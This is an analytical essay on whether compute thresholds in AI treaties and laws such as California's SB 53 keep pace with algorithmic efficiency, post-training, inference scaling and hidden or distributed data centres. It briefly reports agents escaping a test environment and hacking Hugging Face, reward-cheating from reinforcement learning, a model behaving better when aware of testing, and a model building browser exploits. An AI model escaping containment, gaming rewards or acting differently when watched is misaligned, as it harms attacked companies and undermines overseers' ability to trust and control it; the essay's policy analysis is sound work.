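With a fiftyfold gain each year, the top of the range, 10^24 FLOP would be enough after 14 months, but at the bottom of the range it would never be enough.

Treaties are slow by comparison. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years from signing to enter into force. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 4,000-fold in that time.

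The formula assumes that g stays constant, so it is unreliable for distant projections. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP in ten years, which a single H100 could perform in little more than an hour. Matching a frontier model presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, and progress would have to slow before reaching it. That minimum is unknown and could be far below any limit that states have considered.

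The pace can also increase. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capability index rose 90% faster from April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Developers were also using more compute, so this doesn't measure g directly, but a treaty based on the trend up to early 2024 would have been out of date within months.

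Something similar may be happening now. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a pre-trained model predicts unseen text, has been falling four to ten times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Gains in capability scores have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about what this means. Larger runs could explain part of the faster fall, but if better methods explain much of it, an estimate of g from 2025 data may already be too low for pre-training.

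### Do small runs gain as much as large ones?

The step from 10^26 down to 10^24 depends on the unstated assumption that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues make this assumption openly because they lack the data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it on a small scale, and it failed for the innovations that mattered most.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error. On small models, most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains would predict a 21.7-fold increase in training efficiency, but all the improvements together, including the change of network design described next, increased it 7.9-fold.

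Gundlach and colleagues next compared LSTMs and Transformers across a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, while the Transformer, the basis of today's language models, processes the tokens of a passage together. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. When they extended the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, they estimated an advantage of several hundredfold.

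A second innovation also saves more compute in larger training runs. Around 2022, developers learned to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, whereas earlier advice had favoured larger models with relatively less text. At 2023 budgets, this change cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7, but it makes little difference in small runs.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs, and these two changes make up 88% of it in logarithmic terms. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been only about twentyfold.

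Small runs may therefore catch up more slowly than the formula implies. Suppose, for illustration, that methods improve sixfold a year for runs of 10^26 FLOP, fourfold for runs of 10^25 and 2.7-fold for runs of 10^24. The compute needed for a given capability would then take about 3.4 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, instead of the 2.6 years it would take at a constant sixfold rate.

This evidence is too limited to rely on heavily. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than a frontier model may have, and the large multipliers come from extending a fitted curve over many orders of magnitude. The work does not test innovations after 2023, better data, or reinforcement learning. The poor result for small runs applies to runs of 10^16 FLOP, while the several-hundredfold advantage of Transformers already appears at 10^22.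 A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger still and benefits from both of the big innovations. It is unclear whether the next ones will need even more compute to be useful.

The same experiments reveal a problem with writing g into an agreement. When a series of ever-larger models all use the same modern design, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year if measured against an LSTM, but not at all if measured against an ordinary Transformer. Nobody has invented anything new in either case. A and B could therefore study the same models and report different rates of progress, each with some justification, unless they had agreed beforehand on the method for comparison.

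Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many innovations work better at large scale but thinks this only slightly distorts the figures that matter. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves very quickly on a fixed stock of chips. To answer that, he needs to know how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped growing, as they would under a treaty limit.

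His argument depends on how AI companies probably measure their own progress. Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It estimates from its records that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of a little over threefold. Part of that gain may exist only because the newer run was bigger. To remove this part, the company could train a smaller version with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that version, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

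The correction is modest because the company compares methods only a year apart, during which its runs grew only threefold. Gundlach and colleagues find a much larger effect because they compare methods across a decade in which compute grew enormously. But Davidson invented the numbers in this example, and he is guessing how companies do the calculation. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

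Both may be right, because they concern different limits. If B keeps training just under 10^26, its runs stay about as large as those on which its methods have already worked, so Davidson's small correction applies and B keeps most of the measured gain. A may instead want to know when a run of 10^24 could produce a model that takes 10^26 today. That run is a hundred times smaller, so the warning from Gundlach and colleagues carries more weight. A limit near the frontier therefore probably weakens at close to the measured rate, while a much lower one may last somewhat longer than the table suggests.

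### Would a limit slow the research?

All of this takes the yearly gain as given, but a treaty might reduce it. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If the best methods work well only in large runs, a developer restricted to smaller runs loses part of the benefit. Researchers may also never discover such methods, because they have little reason to try a technique in a large run if it looks mediocre in a small experiment.

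Every measurement of g so far may be too high for a world in which compute budgets are frozen. The budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period in which researchers measured rising efficiency. If many efficiency gains appear only with scale, some of what looks like steady invention may have come from the growth in budgets.

How much this helps depends on the limit. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on each run leaves plenty of room for experiments. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for more than 1,200 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. All would be legal, and most would be far larger than anything in the studies above. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would restrict research much more, particularly if the number of chips were also limited.

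A compute limit would, however, give developers more reason to improve their methods. Once at the limit, they could no longer get a stronger model by spending more on compute, so they would probably move chips and staff to this work. Their researchers would also start to choose methods that work well just under the limit, rather than at ten times that size. Small runs may seem weak partly because the leading companies have had little reason to optimise them.

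Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, doubts that a limit of 10^26 would hold back a leading company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even without slowing its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

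If Kaplan is right, a limit on single runs doesn't cover most of the compute that drives progress. Restricting the total compute available for research, or the research itself, would address this more directly. MIRI's draft restricts research for this reason. Such restrictions would be much harder to verify than a limit on the number of operations in a run, since B's researchers can test an idea on a few hundred chips.

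### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently the case for erosion rested mainly on estimates. Anthropic supplied more direct evidence on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan said that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief architect, said the same on X, adding that many had used considerably less and that people usually overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. As backslashN notes, he later clarified that the figure includes post-training as well as pre-training.

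If a treaty had limited training to 10^26 FLOP throughout 2026, Anthropic could have built most of that year's Claude models without exceeding the limit. The threshold has weakened quickly since the US government adopted it in October 2023. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, a 10^26 FLOP run at the end of 2026 was equivalent to one about 250 times as large at the end of October 2023. If efficiency grew threefold a year, it was equivalent to one about 30 times as large.

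The disclosure covers most but not all of the Claude models released in 2026. Vladimir Nesov, whose estimates of Anthropic's compute it had just overturned, points out in the discussion under backslashN's post that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, a limit of 10^26 might have stopped the models that worried governments most.

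Anthropic also has stronger models that it has not released. 机器之心 describes three of them, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best released Claude model. The statement about released models does not cover the training compute of these unreleased ones.

Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods available later in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. On those figures, a new model of the same strength would still need about 10^26 operations, and one as strong as Fable 5.2 would need more. The line would therefore have stopped a model of Fable 5's strength at the start of the year but would barely do so at the end. Another year of progress at even the threefold rate would cut the requirement for such a model to about 3 × 10^25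 operations.

The news worried people who want agreements that rely on monitoring compute. backslashN cited Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Its designers considered publication safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use the advances. If frontier models take less compute than outsiders had believed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and publishing the methods would speed this up. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which can't be determined from Anthropic's statement.

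Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25, the level the EU already uses, according to 机器之心. In a reporting law, this change would cover more of Anthropic's own models. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress.

### California's review and the Hugging Face incident

California's SB 53, which has a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, has already failed to cover a serious incident. OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. SB 53 did not apply to the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed,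 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

McCandlish attributes the gap to the threshold. In his December post, he wrote that a recent California review had found that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the scope set by the 10^26 line. If so, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies. For a treaty, that would be the worst kind of missed case, because a dangerous model would exist without any training run having crossed the line.

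But the threshold may not be the whole explanation. As enacted, SB 53 treats a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a hack need not do. Even with a threshold of 10^25, the state might have had no right to a report under that clause.

McCandlish probably had in mind a set of recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered after the hack. On 18 September, Newsom told state agencies to prepare proposals by 16 November on independent verification, auditors inside AI companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Two days after the deadline, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

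The Department of Technology's yearly review of the threshold is a separate process, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department accepted public comments only until the end of May 2026, before the hack and half a year before Anthropic's disclosure, so the comments probably don't address either event.

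The law also sets criteria for the department to weigh, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A developer should be able to tell, before training begins if possible, whether the definition will cover its model. The test should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to verify the result. These criteria favour compute over any measure of a finished model's capabilities, even after compute has become a poor guide to them. Rival states would want the same qualities in a breach trigger, and outside verification would matter most to them.

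An annual review can keep a reporting law roughly up to date, though the department only makes recommendations and the Legislature has to act on them. States in a treaty would find this harder, since each change to the limit would need the consent of a rival that might benefit from leaving it alone. Even yearly updates are slow at the current pace. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a threshold that matches the frontier at one report will be six times too high by the next.

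## What does a training threshold miss when models gain ability after pre-training?

A developer can make its best model considerably stronger without starting another large pre-training run. It can train the model further, teach it from the answers of a better model, or give it more time on each problem. Most rules on frontier AI barely account for this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that the United States, the EU, the UK and China were basing their laws largely on the idea that larger pre-training runs lead to more capable AI, just as the leading companies were turning to other methods.

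### How a finished model improves

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A developer might have the model attempt a mathematics problem 16 times. A program marks the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the correct ones more likely. After millions of attempts, the model gets much better at splitting a problem into parts, checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail.

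In distillation, a model learns by copying a stronger model's solutions instead of by trial and error, which takes very little compute. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens each requires 6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26.

A model can perform better with the same parameters if it writes pages of working before it answers, or if many copies attempt the same task and a checker picks the best result. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it reported that scores on a hard mathematics benchmark rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that extra inference helps most when a solution is easy to verify, or when the task would take a person a long time.

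Developers can also turn inference into lasting ability. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, and played better than the network alone. After every 25,000 games, the developers trained the network to predict the moves it had chosen with the search, then repeated the cycle with the improved network. Within 72 hours, the program won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level even without the search. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no company make this cycle work for language models, and he thinks it might stall early. If it does work, a series of modest training runs could add up to a large gain in ability.

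### Equal loss, unequal scores

The companies' own data show how much capability comes from these later stages. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and compared both sets with a capability index. The table gives the numbers as 机器之心 reports them, with scores from Epoch AI's public index as a check.

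| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index than GPT-4o, which has almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which predicts text clearly better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. GPT-4.5 was also an unusually large model, so a limit on pre-training compute could have stopped it while allowing the stronger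 o3.

The scores combine the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. For example, Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, so its lead over Claude 3.5 reflects both. The distinction hardly matters for a limit on pre-training compute, which covers neither.

The work of Ho and colleagues allows a rough conversion of these points into training compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on their capability scale and about 24 points apart on Epoch AI's index. Combined with their estimate of what extra compute adds, this implies that ten times as much training compute adds about 9 points. The 18 points between GPT-4o and o3 on the public index would then correspond to roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. The compute estimate is very uncertain, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

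Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. However, the loss data have weaknesses: OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of text and changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

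The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that each company's progress speeds up once, when it starts using reinforcement learning for reasoning at large scale. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, a state whose developers have not yet adopted this method could still get a similar speedup after signing a treaty that limits only pre-training.

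OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which suggests that pre-training has started to matter more again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham put the speed-up at about sevenfold in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). A limit on pre-training would probably have slowed OpenAI very little between 2023 and 2025, but it could slow the company more today.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

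The best available estimate of how inference compute substitutes for pre-training compute comes from a 2023 Epoch AI study that Ord cites. Using ten times as much inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. The gains often level off once inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten.

At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need between 10 and about 125 times its usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^26. In a more extreme example from Ord, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. With the same increase in inference compute, that model would perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the low end of the exchange-rate range, and like one trained with 10^28 at the high end.

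The study also predates reasoning models, which developers train to use more inference. OpenAI has shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord thinks that deep research, an OpenAI system based on o3, may well outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP. MIRI lists the uncertain effect of post-training and inference among the weaknesses of its FLOP limits.

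Ability gained through inference requires extra compute for every task. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. B would need far more chips to use such a model throughout its economy. But many of the uses a rival fears require only a few good answers, and B could use 100,000 times the usual amount of compute on those.

Some dangerous work is already cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model with publicly downloadable weights, worked out flaws in the Firefox browser from patches that had not yet reached users. It then built working exploits for six versions at about $1,000 each. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, $1,000 buys about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/70,000 of 10^26.

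### What 10^26 operations buy without a training run

Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so for a model with 100 billion active parameters,

tokens = 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^14

B could therefore use the compute of one training run at the threshold to generate about 500 trillion tokens without training anything. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so B could run roughly 320,000 such agents for a year. The number would be lower in practice, because agents also read a great deal and long texts take more compute per token.

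About 7,900 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do this work in a year. Chips often run at a much lower share of their peak speed when they generate text, because reading data from memory slows them down. At 10% of peak speed, B would need about 32,000 H100s.

Suppose B puts the agents to work on AI research. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that use by its value at list prices. If B's agents find better training methods, B's next permitted run will produce a stronger model. The agents would have used as much compute as a training run at the threshold, but a rule on training would not count any of it.

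B could also take a model from before the agreement and train it further. xAI reportedly spent about 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, roughly as much as on pre-training. A rule that counts compute from all training stages, as SB 53 and the EU guidelines do, would include post-training, but a limit on pre-training alone would miss it.

Ord considers Grok 4's improvement small for that much compute, and blames the inefficiency of reinforcement learning. The improvement looks larger on Epoch AI's index, where Grok 3 scores 139 and Grok 4 scores 147, about the same as o3. By the rough conversion above, that gain is equivalent to almost a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although xAI may have made other improvements.

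### The 10^23 limit on post-training

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues partly closes this gap by separately limiting each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP. That limit is strict by the standards of reasoning models. MIRI puts the total compute for DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training accounted for about a fifth of that, which is about eight times the limit. Grok 4's post-training used about a thousand times the limit.

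It still leaves room for a good deal of reinforcement learning. If the model trains on every token it generates, each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it. For a model with 100 billion active parameters,

tokens = 10^23 ÷ (8 × 10^11) ≈ 1.25 × 10^11

This allows about 12.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. That is probably too few to build a leading general model, but it could be plenty for a narrow skill, such as finding flaws in one kind of software. A model with ten times as many active parameters would get only a tenth as many attempts. The limit is therefore tighter for the largest models, which usually worry governments most, but it gives developers a reason to specialise smaller ones.

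The limit barely constrains distillation. The run of 6 × 10^20 FLOP described earlier is below even 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval. The draft's main protection is that nobody may train a new teacher above 10^24 FLOP, so the best teachers would be models that existed before the agreement. Students usually do not get far beyond their teachers, though that could change if something like AlphaGo Zero's cycle works for language models.

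A treaty that limits pre-training without limiting post-training may also make models less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which creates alignment problems of its own. A model trained this way learns to earn rewards, and a mistake in how the developer awards them can teach it to cheat.

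Kaplan supports this with scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. According to 机器之心, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, and the score fell with each larger model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Results from four models made by one company are weak evidence on which to base a treaty, and Kaplan was arguing against a competitor's proposal. But the incentive is real enough, and it is a reason to limit both stages if states limit either.

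### Could a treaty limit inference without banning ordinary use?

A cap on total inference compute would affect ordinary users first. Suppose a service answers a billion questions a day, each taking 1,000 tokens, with a model of 100 billion active parameters. In a year it performs 7.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly three-quarters of what the 320,000 research agents would use. The total is very weak evidence of whether B is using its chips to help people with their homework or to design its next model.

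A cap on each task would still allow ordinary uses such as homework help, but it would be almost impossible to check. An ordinary answer of 5,000 tokens takes about 10^15 operations. A task with 10,000 times as much inference takes 10^19, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in about seven hours. B could also divide one large task into many small ones, and companies have good reasons to let agents work for hours on their software.

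States could instead restrict the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest letting groups of perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. Each group could still serve users, because sending text requires little bandwidth, but the slow outside links would keep the groups from efficiently training a large model together. The paper also proposes developing chips that can only run models. Both measures protect ordinary use, but they restrict only training, not inference. They would not fully prevent reinforcement learning either, since the isolated groups could generate millions of attempts at tasks and send the text to a separate training cluster.

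Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement may eventually have to cover post-training or inference. They write that monitoring inference is hard because inspectors need to know about every running copy of a model. They suggest keeping the weights locked inside one data centre and watching it closely. That could work for a developer's secret models, but not for models that anyone can already download.

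Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models that developers have prepared for heavy inference. He worries that this would make the rule less clear. Reasoning at length is now standard, so the lower threshold would cover most leading models and become the main one in practice.

The more promising approach is to limit what the strongest models may do. According to Faisal, Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Customers would notice little, because the rule concerns the developer's own use. States would have difficulty verifying compliance, because state A would need inspectors inside state B's companies with access to their usage records. The rule would also only delay the research, unless the waiting period depended on passing safety tests.

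### Inference also needs chips

Defenders of compute limits can reply that running enough inference to change the balance of power also takes an enormous number of chips, which are hard to hide. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Running without a break, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. To run even a tenth of them, B would need about a tenth of that hardware. Ord adds that training compute will still matter, because models trained with more compute also benefit from longer reasoning.

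This is a good answer to the worry about a large hidden workforce of AI agents. It is less reassuring about tasks that need only a few thousand dollars of inference, like the attacks on Firefox. More efficient models also reduce the number of chips B would need. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, so a tenth of the hardware could run 190 million.

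Chip counts also understate how fast inference capacity grows. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work per unit of computing speed. If a treaty froze B's total FLOP/s but let it replace old chips with new ones, B could still run more agents each year.

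Even if A knows exactly how many chips B has, it does not know what B uses them for, and inference may be spread over more sites than training. If the treaty limits only training, B can use all its chips for inference without breaching it. This favours the state with the most hardware. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Under a training-only limit, the United States could therefore run about seven times as much inference as China. China would have good reason to ask for a limit on chips as well, and the United States would have good reason to refuse.

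## Could a rival detect a run that is small or spread over several sites?

A training limit restrains B only if A can find the chips that B might use to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore say that inspectors must control the chips wherever somebody has enough of them to violate an agreement. Inspectors have to prevent violations at the facilities they monitor, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips elsewhere. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

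### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Once a chip is in a declared facility, inspectors can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the work that the operator declared. If they still have doubts, they can have the building's power cut. A lower limit means more facilities to watch and higher costs, but it does not make any one chip harder to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten call such a system technically sufficient, which is true mainly because inspectors can have the power cut. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most methods for verifying AI agreements still needed years of development.

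New chips are also manageable, because so few companies can make them. Governments could track each chip from the factory to a data centre and, as a last resort, halt production. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. If that changed, the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

Finding existing chips is harder. If governments track new chips successfully, they need to do this search only once, when the agreement begins. But smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to estimate how much is already known. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller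 companies and unknown owners. But it had located the facilities for only 15% of all the chips.

A government could find more than that, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The uncertainty may be greatest in China, where it would matter most to the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

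### What satellites can see

A can search by satellite without B's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the consumption of 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much bigger buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

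The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the study did not test any sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than researchers do. But nobody was trying to conceal the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government such as B's could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult.

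Electricity records could help, but A would need the cooperation of B's utilities. A steady load of 10 MW is visible in those records, though smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A would also have many more data centres to check if B used smaller ones. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and these estimates may leave out many company-owned and Chinese facilities.

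### How long would a small site need?

A smaller site takes longer to reach a compute limit. The figures in the table are based on each H100 sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of its peak speed.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
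| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

These numbers are fairly reassuring for a limit of 10^26. A site just small enough for satellites to miss would need more than nine months for one forbidden run, which gives A time to hear about it from a supplier or an employee. For a limit of 10^24, the same site would need only three days. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives an accused state five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors. In six days, 10,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, so B would have finished a run at twice the limit before the inspectors arrived.

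Even a slow run causes a problem if the trigger is crossing the compute threshold. If A discovers B's secret run, planned for 3 × 10^26 FLOP, when it has reached only 5 × 10^25, B has not yet violated a treaty that limits only training runs. If A waits until the run crosses the threshold, B will have a model at the limit by the time A may respond. For A to respond sooner, the trigger has to be something that happens earlier, and the obvious candidate is possession of an unregistered cluster.

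Scher and colleagues propose that states register their clusters on a schedule that follows the same arithmetic. They assume 8-bit operations at 50% of peak speed, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the table. At that speed, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, 1,000 in about 12 days and 100 in 117 days. Under the plan, authorities register clusters of these sizes by day 1, day 10 and day 100, shortly before each could complete a forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete one in under three hours, so authorities would have to know about it before the agreement began.

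Better algorithms shorten all these times for a given capability. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls sixfold a year, a run that would take 290 days on 10,000 H100s today would take 48 days on the same chips next year. Newer chips also fit more computing power into the same building.

A large training run can already fit on a small site. In August 2026, Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and trains models in the open, started work on its largest model yet. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives it 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training was due to end on 1 December. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) puts the total at 2.7 × 10^24 and reports that the run uses 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each rack draws about 0.2 MW, based on figures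 in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so the run needs only around 2 MW. It would use almost three times the compute allowed in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only about a fifth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a site.

Marin is easy to detect because it publishes its progress live. Its whole team had grown to ten full-time staff, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), and a secret project of that size would have few people who could report it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect human sources to become less useful because smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less attention.

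### One run over several sites

A developer can also spread one run over several sites. In the simplest method, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data. The sites then combine their adjustments to keep the copies identical, which requires exchanging a great deal of data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet.

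A large company could probably spread a training run over distant sites with little extra time or expense. Epoch AI modelled a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. It estimated that exchanging data would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get enough power, because a single site is simpler to run.

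Satellites would detect all 23 sites of such a run, because each would draw at least 300 MW. It would be harder for A to establish that the sites were training the same model.

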